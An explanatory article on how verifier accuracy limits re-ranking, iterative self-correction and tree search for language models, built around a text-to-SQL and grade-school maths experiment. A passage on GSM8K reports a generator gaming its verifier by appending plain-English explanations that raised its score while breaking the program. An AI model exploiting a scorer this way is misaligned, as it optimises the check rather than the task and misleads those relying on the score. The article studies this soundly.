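# Why tree search and iterative self-correction need highly accurate verifiers to beat re-ranking

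## What do re-ranking, iterative correction and tree search ask of a verifier?

Re-ranking, iterative correction and tree search all use more computation on a single question to get a better answer from a large language model. In re-ranking, the model writes several complete answers and the system keeps one. In iterative correction, the model rewrites a complete answer over several rounds. In tree search, the model builds an answer step by step, and the system concentrates on extending the partial answers that look best. All three need a way to tell good candidates from bad ones.

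*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) divides systems that use re-ranking, iterative correction or tree search into three parts. The generator is the language model that proposes full or partial answers. The verifier judges those answers, and can be a second language model, the same model with a different prompt, a set of software tests or a proof checker. The planning method connects the two by determining what the generator writes next, when the verifier scores it, and which answer to return. In the paper's experiment, tree search overtook re-ranking only once the verifier was about 90% accurate. Part of the reason is that each method uses the verifier's verdicts differently.

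### One question, five queries

One of the tasks Chen and colleagues used is turning a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Their sample prompts include the question "What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from?", which is about a concert database whose `singer` table includes each singer's name, country and age. Suppose the generator produces the five queries below. The first comes from Chen and colleagues' prompts, and the other four and all the scores are illustrative.

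| Query | What it returns | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT DISTINCT country FROM singer WHERE age > 20` | the right answer | 0.81 |
| `SELECT DISTINCT country FROM singer WHERE age >= 20` | also the countries of singers aged exactly 20 | 0.74 |
| `SELECT country FROM singer WHERE age > 20` | the right countries, with repeats | 0.62 |
| `SELECT DISTINCT name, country FROM singer WHERE age > 20` | an unwanted column of names | 0.58 |
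| `SELECT DISTINCT nationality FROM singer WHERE age > 20` | an error, since the column does not exist | 0.30 |

In the basic setup of Chen and colleagues, the verifier is a language model prompted to judge whether a SQL query is correct. It receives the question, one candidate query and two worked examples, one right and one wrong. The query's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as its next word.

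### Re-ranking

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an early verifier for this method. For each school maths problem they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. The procedure is short:

1. Sample *n* complete answers from the generator.
2. Score each answer once.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

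On the singer question, re-ranking takes five calls to the verifier, and the correct query gets the highest score, 0.81. Only the top of the ranking affects the result. If the verifier had given the `nationality` query, which does not run, 0.70 instead of 0.30, the correct query would still have ranked first. A much smaller error, giving the `age >= 20` query 0.85 instead of 0.74, would have given the user a wrong answer. Halving every score would not change the result, because the order would stay the same.

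Some verifiers return only a pass or a fail. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) models this case as choosing at random among the candidates that pass and returning no answer if none do.

Iyengar also splits the chance of success into the chance that a right candidate exists and the chance that the system selects it if it does. The first is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is right. If the generator solves a given problem with probability *p* on each try, its coverage of that problem after *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Using the average solve rate in this formula can overstate coverage across a set of problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average solve rate of 27% on a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if every problem were equally hard. Iyengar gets 61% from the measured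 solve rates for each problem, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

In re-ranking, the model generates all the candidate answers before the verifier evaluates any of them. The verifier therefore affects which candidate the user receives, but not coverage, meaning whether the candidates include a correct answer. In iterative correction and tree search, the verifier also affects which candidates are generated.

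### Iterative correction

The best-known early version is Self-Refine, from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*: one model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, and the loop returns the last version. When one model fills all three roles like this, the method is self-correction. Chen and colleagues gave the verifier's score a larger part:

1. Sample several complete answers and score them.
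2. If the best score is above 0.99, stop and return that answer.
3. Otherwise, pass the best answer to the generator with an instruction to fix it, and sample the same number of revisions.
4. Score the revisions and carry the best one into the next round.
5. Stop after ten rounds, or after three rounds in a row without a higher score.

On the singer question, the verifier again ranks the right query first, but its score of 0.81 is below the 0.99 threshold, so the query goes back for correction. The instruction tells the generator to correct "the buggy SQL query" whether or not there is a bug. The sample correction prompt that Chen and colleagues print labels this same correct query "Buggy SQL". A generator told to fix a correct query may well break it. Suppose one revision joins `singer` to the table of concert appearances, which drops every singer who has never performed, and the verifier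 gives this more thorough-looking query 0.88. The revision then replaces the right query. The loop ends after three more rounds bring no higher score, and the user gets a wrong answer after 25 verdicts, whereas re-ranking had the right one after five.

Chen and colleagues saw this overwriting in their own runs. Iterative correction needs a verifier that ranks candidates correctly, as re-ranking does, but the scores themselves must also be accurate because the method uses them to decide when to stop. It may revise a right answer that scores too low, and it stops at a wrong answer that scores above 0.99.

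### Tree search

Tree search acts on verdicts before any answer is finished. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom named in 2006 in work on game-playing programs, estimates the worth of a position by playing games from it to the end, often with random moves. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, applied tree search to language models by having GPT-4 both propose intermediate steps and rate how promising they were. Chen and colleagues use a variant of the Monte Carlo method in which one step is one clause of SQL. The program keeps a list of partial queries with their scores and repeats five operations:

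1. *Select* the partial query with the highest score.
2. *Expand* it by sampling possible next clauses from the generator.
3. *Simulate* by letting the generator complete each extended query.
4. *Evaluate* the completed queries with the verifier. Each new clause gets the best score among its completions.
5. *Update* the list with the extended queries and their scores. If one of them is a complete query, return it.

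The search starts with an empty query. In this example, the first five completions are the queries in the table. The opening `SELECT DISTINCT country` has two completions, scored 0.81 and 0.74, and takes the higher score, 0.81. `SELECT country` gets 0.62, `SELECT DISTINCT name, country` gets 0.58, and `SELECT DISTINCT nationality` gets 0.30. The search keeps the highest-scoring opening, samples FROM clauses for it, completes and scores the resulting queries, and then does the same for the WHERE clause. With five completions per clause, the verifier scores 15 completions for a three-clause query.

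If one early verdict changes, so that the query with the extra column of names scores 0.90, its opening moves to the head of the list. This opening is not viable, meaning that it has no correct completion, because no ordinary continuation can remove the extra column. As long as its continuations score near 0.90, the search keeps extending it until the query is complete, then stops without ever extending `SELECT DISTINCT country`. A verdict in tree search therefore determines what the generator writes next, so a wrong one can lower coverage as well as lead to a wrong final choice.

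The opening `SELECT country` shows a subtler problem, which is that a verifier can score a completion correctly and still undervalue its branch. The one completion of this opening returned repeated countries, so the verifier was right to give it a low score. But adding `GROUP BY country` at the end would list each country once, so the opening can still lead to a correct query.

### Whole answers and single steps

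An outcome reward model is trained to judge a complete answer, while a process reward model is trained to judge the steps. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on outcomes. They counted a solution as correct if it reached the correct final answer, even though some of those solutions had flawed reasoning. Outcome scoring would also accept the `age >= 20` query on any database where no singer is exactly 20, because it returns the same results there as the correct query.

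Training a verifier on labels for individual steps can help even when it only has to choose among finished answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models by having each pick one solution out of 500, and the model trained on step labels did significantly better than those trained on outcomes. Search also needs a verifier that can judge where an unfinished answer may lead, because a step can be free of mistakes without bringing the solution any closer to a correct answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that ordinary reward models may overlook this potential.

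A verifier can estimate where a partial solution leads in several ways. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each partial solution to an arithmetic puzzle as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Chen and colleagues completed partial queries and scored the results. This is slow, but in a preliminary study they found that language models struggled to judge the partial queries directly. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a common shortcut for labelling training data, which is to count a step as correct if a language model can reach a valid final answer from it within a fixed number of tries. The label therefore depends on the model used, because a weak model may fail to reach the answer even from a viable step.

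Some tree searches need only outcome verdicts. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a family of methods in which every node is a complete answer and every branch is a rewrite. These methods look rather like iterative correction that keeps several drafts at once.

### Counting the errors

A verifier makes a false accept when it passes a wrong candidate, and a false reject when it fails a right or viable one. Madaan and colleagues found false accepts in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although it solved only about 75% of the problems. If both figures cover the same problems, it passed at least three quarters of its wrong answers. Yao and colleagues found a false reject in their crossword experiments, where GPT-4 judged "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", to be a misspelling of "agenda". Such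 a verdict makes the search abandon a branch that may be correct. With this pruning switched off, the search found three solutions that the pruned search had missed, but it performed worse overall.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, define the two error rates as conditional probabilities:

- false accept rate = P(pass | the candidate is wrong)
- false reject rate = P(fail | the candidate is right)

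The false-reject and false-accept rates have different denominators, so one can be high while the other is zero. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based answer checker with 10.4% false rejects and no false accepts, and a language-model verifier with 16.2% false rejects and 33.6% false accepts.

Chen and colleagues measure pairwise accuracy by taking a right and a wrong candidate for the same question and counting how often the right one scores higher. The table above contains four such pairs, all in the correct order. If the `age >= 20` query scored 0.85 instead, pairwise accuracy would drop to 75% and re-ranking would fail on this question. A related measure is AUROC, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one.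 Researchers often compute AUROC over all problems together, but selection only happens among candidates for the same problem. Pooling can therefore inflate the AUROC of a verifier that simply gives higher scores on easy problems. For a verifier of software fixes, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 with the problems pooled and 0.75 within single problems.

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether they sit at a sensible level. A verifier that gives every right answer 0.30 and every wrong one 0.20 has perfect pairwise accuracy, but it would never trigger a stopping rule set at 0.99. Among real verifiers, too, the better ranker can be worse at judging single answers. On Spider, one of the SQL test sets Chen and colleagues used, GPT-4-Turbo had higher pairwise accuracy than a fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, 76.5% to 69.7%. But the smaller model was better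 at labeling single queries as right or wrong, scoring 67.2 to 54.9 on macro F1, which weights both classes equally.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct pass-or-fail verdicts, can also be misleading. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write verifier programs for 222 agent tasks and tested the programs on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions. A program that rejects everything would be useless but still correct on 69% of those cases. Yin and colleagues therefore average the accuracy on valid solutions with the accuracy on invalid ones, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

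Verifiers with nearly the same balanced accuracy can perform very differently. Programs by Kimi K3 accepted 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 83.2% of invalid ones, an average of 76.7%. Programs by GPT-5.6-sol accepted 56.8% and rejected 96.0%, an average of 76.4%. Suppose each verifier checks one right answer and 19 wrong ones, its errors on different candidates are independent, and the final answer is chosen at random from those it accepts. The stricter GPT-5.6-sol verifier then yields the right answer about 40% of the time, and the more lenient Kimi K3 verifier about 20%. The lenient verifier would keep more viable paths in a search that drops a branch at its first failing verdict. If the same rates held for partial answers, a viable path that needs three passes in a row would survive 35% of the time under the lenient verifier and 18% under the strict one.

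## What happened when verifier accuracy was varied in a controlled experiment?

Real verifiers differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore built an artificial verifier that looked up the known answer and then made errors at a rate they could set. They used it to run re-ranking, iterative correction and tree search on the same problems at several levels of accuracy. They then replaced it with language models to test whether any were accurate enough for the other two methods to beat re-ranking.

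### The generator and the test problems

Chen and colleagues presented the work at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024, and the models in it date from 2023. In every experiment, CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, generated five candidates at a time.

The experiment used problems from three public datasets. Spider and Bird contain plain-language questions about databases, each with a reference SQL query. GSM8K contains the school maths problems that Cobbe and colleagues published with their verifier. For GSM8K, the generator wrote a short Python program to compute each answer, and each step of the tree search was one line of code.

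Chen and colleagues used 400 questions from Spider, 300 from Bird and 500 from GSM8K. For the two SQL sets, they took 100 questions from each level of difficulty, which makes their samples harder than the full collections. The hardest level makes up a third of the Bird sample but only 9.4% of Bird's full development set. Their baseline was greedy generation, in which the generator writes a single answer by always choosing the most likely next word, without a verifier. It solved 62.3% of the Spider questions, 16.0% of those from Bird and 39.4% of those from GSM8K.

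Models have become much better at this task since then. According to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, language-model scores on Bird's public leaderboard rose from just below 70% in 2024 to 82% in 2026. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports scores of 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, both general-purpose models. The harder sample explains only part of the gap between these scores and CodeLlama's 16%. Even if every Bird question that CodeLlama solved had come from the easiest level, adjusting for the usual mix of difficulties would raise its score to only about 29%.

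### An oracle with adjustable errors

An oracle is a verifier that consults the known correct answer, which is possible in an experiment but not in deployment. For the maths problems, Chen and colleagues' oracle was simple: a program scored 1 if it produced the right number and 0 if it didn't. For SQL they gave partial credit, in four steps:

1. Run the candidate query and the reference query, and keep the first five rows of each result.
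2. Compare the two results row by row, in order, and count the cells that match.
3. Divide this count by the number of cells in the reference result, and separately by the number in the candidate's result.
4. Take the harmonic mean of the two fractions as the score, *s*.

In the paper's worked example, the reference query returns four countries with their ID numbers, or eight cells. The candidate returns three rows, or six cells, three of which match the reference. The matching cells make up 3/8 of the reference result and 3/6 of the candidate's, so *s* = (2 × 0.375 × 0.5) / (0.375 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43.

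Chen and colleagues then added errors through an accuracy setting, τ. Each time the verifier scored a candidate, it drew a random number between 0 and 1. If the number was below τ, it returned the true score *s*, and otherwise it returned 1 − *s*. At τ = 1.0, the verifier was the unmodified oracle. At τ = 0.9, it inverted about one score in ten, giving 0 to a perfect query or 1 to a worthless one. Inversion changes scores near the middle only slightly, such as from 0.43 to 0.57.

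The setting τ is closely related to pairwise accuracy, the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right candidate scores higher. Take a right maths program with a true score of 1 and a wrong one with a true score of 0. There are three possible outcomes:

- With probability τ², the verifier inverts neither score, and the right program wins.
- With probability 2τ(1 − τ), it inverts exactly one, and the programs tie.
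- With probability (1 − τ)², it inverts both, and the wrong program wins.

At τ = 0.9 these probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%. If a coin toss settles each tie, the right program wins with probability τ² + τ(1 − τ), which simplifies to τ. Without the coin toss, only 81% of pairs are ordered correctly. Both results fit Chen and colleagues' description of the simulated verifier's accuracy as "at most τ".

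The errors are random, so they don't depend on how convincing a wrong answer looks. Language models don't err so evenly, which is one reason to be careful about applying a value of τ from this experiment to them.

### How the three methods responded

Re-ranking improved roughly linearly as τ rose. On the SQL questions, however, all three methods outperformed greedy generation only once τ reached about 0.8. Below that level, taking the generator's first answer without using a verifier could work better.

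Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction on all three problem sets at every setting up to τ = 0.8. Its scores rose sharply at τ = 0.9, where it began to overtake the other two methods. Iterative correction's results were usually indistinguishable from re-ranking's until τ reached 1.0, in line with earlier findings that self-correction depends on high-quality feedback.

With the error-free oracle, the three methods solved the following percentages of problems:

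| Problem set | Greedy generation | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird | 16.0 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K | 39.4 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 (100 problems only) |

Re-ranking with an oracle finds a correct answer whenever the generator has written one, so its scores here are essentially the share of questions with at least one correct answer among five samples. On Spider, even a perfect verifier could not lift re-ranking much above 71% without more samples or a better generator. Correction and tree search exceeded that limit because the verifier's verdicts led the generator to write correct answers that were missing from the first five samples. On Spider, this added about 20 correct answers out of 400 questions.

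Tree search and iterative correction both beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin on Spider. On Bird, correction's gain was significant, but tree search's lead over re-ranking, 88 right answers to 81, was not. Neither method significantly beat re-ranking on GSM8K. So even with an oracle, tree search had a significant advantage on only one of the three problem sets.

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the more elaborate methods need at least 90% accuracy to improve significantly on re-ranking. On their conference poster, they claim only that tree search needs about 90% accuracy to start outperforming re-ranking. The poster's claim fits the data better, because the significant gains they report all come from the run at τ = 1.0, while at τ = 0.9 tree search had moved ahead. Iterative correction usually needed more than 90%.

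### Why the oracle did not settle the contest on Bird

Tree search scored 3.4 points below correction on Bird, although both had the same oracle. Chen and colleagues checked this gap with McNemar's test, which suits two methods that have answered the same questions. Both methods solved the same 73 of the 300 questions, and both failed on 187. Those 260 questions don't help show which method is better, so the test uses only the other 40. Correction solved 25 of those, and tree search solved the other 15.

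If each method were equally likely to win any such disagreement, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time. That is above the usual 5% cutoff for significance, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A 10 to 0 split would have given the same ten-question lead, but chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 500 tries.

The paper's caption for these counts appears to name the wrong verifier, a fine-tuned CodeLlama. The counts total 98 right answers for correction and 88 for tree search, which match the oracle run's 32.7% and 29.3%. With the fine-tuned verifier, the totals were about 79 and 65.

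Chen and colleagues also examined the 25 questions that only correction solved. In 12 of them, tree search failed to pick the right partial query from several with the same score. This can happen early in a search, when none of the completions so far is right and the oracle gives them all 0. The scores are then correct but don't help choose a branch. Iterative correction can be in the same position after its first round, but it isn't tied to an opening clause, so the next revision can change any part of the query.

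### A second experiment with noisy scores

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) ran a similar test with a milder kind of error. It converted each verifier score *p* to a logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and converted the result back to a probability. This mostly disturbs verdicts that were already uncertain. A score of 0.99 has a logit of about 4.6, so noise with σ = 1 would almost never push it below 0.5. The method of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, can reverse even a completely certain verdict.

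Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased, by amounts that varied with the method and dataset. Beam search, a form of tree search that keeps a fixed number of the best partial answers at each step, lost more accuracy on the SciQA dataset than the authors' own method. Their method also uses the verifier to choose steps, but it spreads the work over several independent attempts. This supports the idea that search is fragile when scores are noisy, although the contrast was clearest on SciQA and the experiment wasn't designed to find a threshold.

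### Language models in place of the oracle

Chen and colleagues then tested six language models as verifiers: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, two sizes of CodeLlama, and the same two CodeLlama models after fine-tuning on right and wrong SQL queries. They measured pairwise accuracy on right–wrong pairs of candidates from the re-ranking run, with 409 pairs for Spider, 269 for Bird and 1,238 for GSM8K.

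The smaller models did poorly. CodeLlama-13B, judging queries it had written, ordered 58.2% of the Spider pairs correctly and 49.4% of the Bird pairs, which is no better than chance. In half of the 50 incorrectly ordered Bird pairs that the researchers examined, the model had preferred a query that didn't run.

That suggested two fixes that don't require knowing the right answer. The first is to run every candidate and score any that produces an error as 0. The second is to show the verifier what the candidate returned, either the first five rows of a query's result or the number a Python program computed. The table gives pairwise accuracy, in percent, as Chen and colleagues added the two fixes in turn.

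| Verifier | Problem set | Model alone | With error check | With error check and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | Spider | 58.2 | 78.7 | 83.6 |
| | Bird | 49.4 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| | GSM8K | 62.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Spider | 67.0 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| | Bird | 64.3 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| | GSM8K | 72.1 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | Spider | 69.7 | 83.6 | 88.5 |
| | Bird | 62.1 | 82.2 | 85.1 |

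On SQL, most of the improvement came from the error check, a mechanical test of whether a program runs. The check helped much less on GSM8K, where the generator's wrong programs evidently tended to run and return a wrong number. Chen and colleagues couldn't fine-tune a verifier for GSM8K because its training set has no solutions written as programs.

With both additions, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 90.0% accuracy on Spider and nearly that on Bird. If the simulated threshold applied directly to real verifiers, tree search should have performed about as well as re-ranking or slightly better. The next table shows the percentage of questions each combination solved. "Checked" means the verifier had both the error check and the results.

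| Problem set | Verifier | Re-ranking | Correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | CodeLlama-13B | 57.5 | 51.7 | 55.5 |
| Spider | CodeLlama-13B, checked | 65.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Spider | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Spider | GPT-3.5-Turbo, checked | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Spider | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 61.5 | 51.7 | 56.0 |
| Spider | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned and checked | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
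| Spider | Oracle | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird | CodeLlama-13B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Bird | CodeLlama-13B, checked | 21.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.0 | 17.3 | 14.0 |
| Bird | GPT-3.5-Turbo, checked | 22.3 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| Bird | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 14.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Bird | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned and checked | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| Bird | Oracle | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |

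Without the checks, neither correction nor tree search ever beat re-ranking, and on Spider every combination did worse than greedy generation's 62.3%. The checks raised all the scores, but no language-model verifier gave correction or tree search a statistically significant advantage over re-ranking.

The results that showed no significant advantage followed different patterns on the two datasets. On Spider, re-ranking had the best score with two of the three checked verifiers. On Bird, correction scored about three points higher than re-ranking with all three. These three leads aren't independent confirmations because they came from the same 300 questions, but their consistency leaves open the possibility of a real benefit that the sample was too small to establish.

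Replacing the oracle with the fine-tuned and checked CodeLlama hurt correction and tree search more than re-ranking. On Spider, re-ranking lost 0.7 points, correction 8.0 and tree search 8.7. On Bird, the losses were 3.3, 6.4 and 7.6 points. Re-ranking lost less partly because the verifier's choice of candidate rarely affected the result. The 400 Spider questions yielded only 409 pairs of a right and a wrong candidate, about one per question, and for many questions the candidates must have been all right or all wrong.

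### A loop that rewarded explanations

Iterative correction failed most severely on the maths problems. With CodeLlama-13B as both generator and verifier, it solved 10.2% of them, compared with 39.7% for re-ranking and 39.4% for greedy generation. Chen and colleagues explained that when the model was told to fix its program, it copied the old one and added an explanation and a list of corrections in plain English. The added text shared words with the maths problem, which raised the verifier's score, but the revised program didn't work because Python can't run English sentences.

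Correction did less badly with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the verifier, solving 37.0%, because the verifier sometimes gave the first program a score above 0.99, which ended the loop before the generator could add any English. The error check largely fixed the problem. With the error check and the program's result, correction reached 42.2% under CodeLlama-13B and 48.4% under GPT-3.5-Turbo, while re-ranking with the same verifiers reached 42.8% and 47.6%.

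Tree search scored 51.0% on GSM8K with the checked GPT-3.5-Turbo as verifier, the best result on that dataset for any language-model verifier. However, this figure comes from only 100 problems, and tree search was not significantly different from re-ranking on those problems under McNemar's test.

Chen and colleagues left GPT-4-Turbo out of the full runs because of its cost and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to represent the commercial models. Including GPT-4-Turbo might have been informative, because it ordered 93.8% of the GSM8K pairs correctly without any help and was the only verifier clearly above 90%. The original version can no longer be tested because OpenAI shut it off on March 26, 2026, according to a post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

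### What went wrong when re-ranking won

To see why the elaborate methods fell short, Chen and colleagues took the strongest verifier for each task and collected the problems that re-ranking solved but correction or tree search did not. They sorted the failures into verifier errors, where a wrong candidate scored higher than a right one, and exploration errors, where the method stopped before finding a right candidate.

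| Problem set and method | Verifier errors | Exploration errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, correction | 29 | 8 | 37 |
| Spider, tree search | 17 | 11 | 28 |
| Bird, correction | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Bird, tree search | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| GSM8K, correction | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| GSM8K, tree search | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Verifier errors made up at least half of the failures in every row. They were most common in correction on Spider, where they accounted for 29 of 37 failures. In 15 of those 29, the loop had already found a correct query but replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. If correction had kept those 15 queries, it would have solved about 287 Spider questions, slightly more than the 281 that re-ranking solved. Tree search tended to pursue partial programs that the verifier overrated and neglect viable ones.

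These counts cover only the problems on which re-ranking did better. The overall scores imply that it did worse on many others. Correction failed 37 Spider questions that re-ranking solved, but its total was only nine lower, so it must have solved about 28 that re-ranking missed. On Bird, it failed 17 that re-ranking solved and solved about 25 that re-ranking missed. The methods therefore solved noticeably different sets of questions, even where their average scores were close.

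Running the search longer or taking more samples at each step might reduce exploration errors, but Chen and colleagues point out that this would slow down methods that are already slow. They add that every new candidate gives the verifier another chance to overrate a wrong answer.

### Running time

In the simulation, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other two methods. It spent most of that time completing partial programs so that the verifier could evaluate them. With language-model verifiers on Bird, tree search took about 15 to 23 times as long as re-ranking, depending on the verifier, and 3 to 10 times as long as correction, which was slower than in the simulation.

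With the fine-tuned and checked CodeLlama, the average Bird question took 16.4 seconds under re-ranking, 84.5 under correction and 266.3 under tree search. At those speeds, running all 300 questions one after another would take about 82 minutes with re-ranking and 22 hours with tree search, which solved about six fewer questions than re-ranking.

The error check saved time in tree search. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the verifier, the check and the added results together cut the average time from 405.2 to 262.8 seconds, probably because the search stopped pursuing programs that couldn't run. A single query on some Bird databases could take more than ten minutes, so Chen and colleagues fetched only five rows and abandoned any query after 60 seconds.

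Iterative correction became slower as its verifier improved, because a less accurate verifier often ends the loop too early. On Spider, it averaged 1.275 rounds and 21.5 seconds per question at τ = 0.6, and 1.725 rounds and 27.9 seconds at τ = 1.0. If all five candidates are wrong and have a true score of 0, the chance that the verifier inverts at least one score to 1 is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, at τ = 0.6. The loop then stops immediately with a wrong answer. The chance is still 41% at τ = 0.9 and falls to zero only at τ = 1.0.

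### Limits of the experiment

The samples were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three points. On Bird, one percentage point is three questions. Correction and tree search disagreed on 40 questions there, so one of them had to answer at least 27 of those correctly to pass the usual test of significance, a lead of 14 questions, or 4.7 points. The sample was even smaller for tree search on GSM8K, where it was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems. On those 100 problems, tree search with the oracle did not differ significantly from re-ranking. Its score of 73.0% is not directly comparable with re-ranking's 64.1%, which comes from the full set.

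The oracle also relied on Bird's reference queries, many of which are faulty. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in Mini-Dev, an official subset of the development set from which Chen and colleagues drew their questions. One question asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten, so a query that correctly left kindergarten out could count as wrong. When Jin and colleagues corrected a sample of 100 development questions, the score of one SQL system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%.

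Comparing results can also let wrong queries through. In a pilot training run by Thinking Machines, 32.8% of the queries rewarded for matching the reference result were not fully equivalent to the correct query. One computed the average price of a customer's items instead of the average order total, and the two numbers matched only because each order contained a single item. The oracle used by Chen and colleagues would have given such a query the full score, and because it checked only five rows, it left more room for accidental matches.

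These faults harm the simulation less than they harm the tests of language models. Chen and colleagues graded the final answers against the same references that the oracle used, so at τ = 1.0 the verifier agreed almost perfectly with the grader, whether or not the grader was right. A language model has no access to the references. If it correctly prefers a good query over one that matches a faulty reference, its choice counts as a mistake, so even a flawless judge could score below 100% on Bird.

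The experiment covered only programs, which a computer can run and check for errors. Chen and colleagues left out answers written in ordinary language, where neither the error check nor the execution results would be available in the same form. They also tried combining the verifier's score with the generator's estimate of how likely each program was, but dropped this after early trials gave mixed results.

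All the results come from a single generator, CodeLlama-13B. Its first five samples included a right answer for only 27% of the Bird questions, so correction and tree search had many chances to find one that the samples had missed. A stronger generator would more often include a right answer in its first five samples, leaving fewer questions on which these methods could improve on re-ranking. It might also make better use of each verdict by repairing a faulty query that CodeLlama would merely have copied.

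## How do verifier errors limit re-ranking?

Tree search and iterative correction are worth their extra computation only if they beat re-ranking, which also gets worse when the verifier makes mistakes. This loss is easiest to calculate when the verifier only passes or fails each answer and the system returns a passing answer at random.

### The precision of an accepted answer

For a single problem, three rates determine the result:

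- *p* is the chance that an answer from the generator is right.
- *t* is the chance that the verifier passes a right answer, or 1 minus the false reject rate.
- *f* is the chance that it passes a wrong answer, which is the false accept rate.

A new answer is right and passes with probability *p·t*. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)·*f*. The precision of the verifier is the share of passing answers that are right:

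precision = *p·t* / (*p·t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time and the verifier judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are right, and 270 of those pass. The other 700 are wrong, and 70 of those pass. Precision is therefore 270/340, or 79%.

With only five samples, the verifier may also reject every answer. Each answer passes with probability 0.34, so all five fail with probability 0.66⁵, or 12.5%. If the system then returns one of the rejected answers at random, that answer is right only 4.5% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.875 × 0.794 + 0.125 × 0.045, or about 70%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

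| Verifier's accuracy on right and wrong answers | Precision | Chance that none of five passes | Success with five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 3% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% | 5% | 38% |
| 70% | 50% | 7% | 48% |
| 80% | 63% | 9% | 58% |
| 90% | 79% | 13% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 17% | 83% |

Each ten-point increase in verifier accuracy raises the success rate by 8 to 13 points, much like the roughly linear rise with τ that Chen and colleagues saw in their simulation. In this example, re-ranking beats a single random sample whenever the verifier does better than a coin toss. On SQL, Chen and colleagues found that re-ranking needed a verifier accuracy of about 80%, but they compared it with greedy generation, which can be more accurate than a random sample.

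Harder problems lower precision sharply. If the generator is right only 5% of the time, 1,000 answers include 50 right ones, of which 45 pass the same 90% verifier, and 950 wrong ones, of which 95 pass. Precision falls to 45/140, or 32%. The reason is clearer in terms of odds:

odds that a passing answer is right = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*

A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by nine. If 30% of candidates are right, about 79% of the accepted answers will be right, but if only 5% of candidates are right, that falls to about 32%. To raise it to 90%, the verifier must accept right answers at 21 times the rate of wrong ones when 30% of candidates are right, and at 171 times the rate when 5% are. If it accepts 90% of right answers, it can accept at most 4.3% of wrong answers in the first case and about 0.5% in the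 second.

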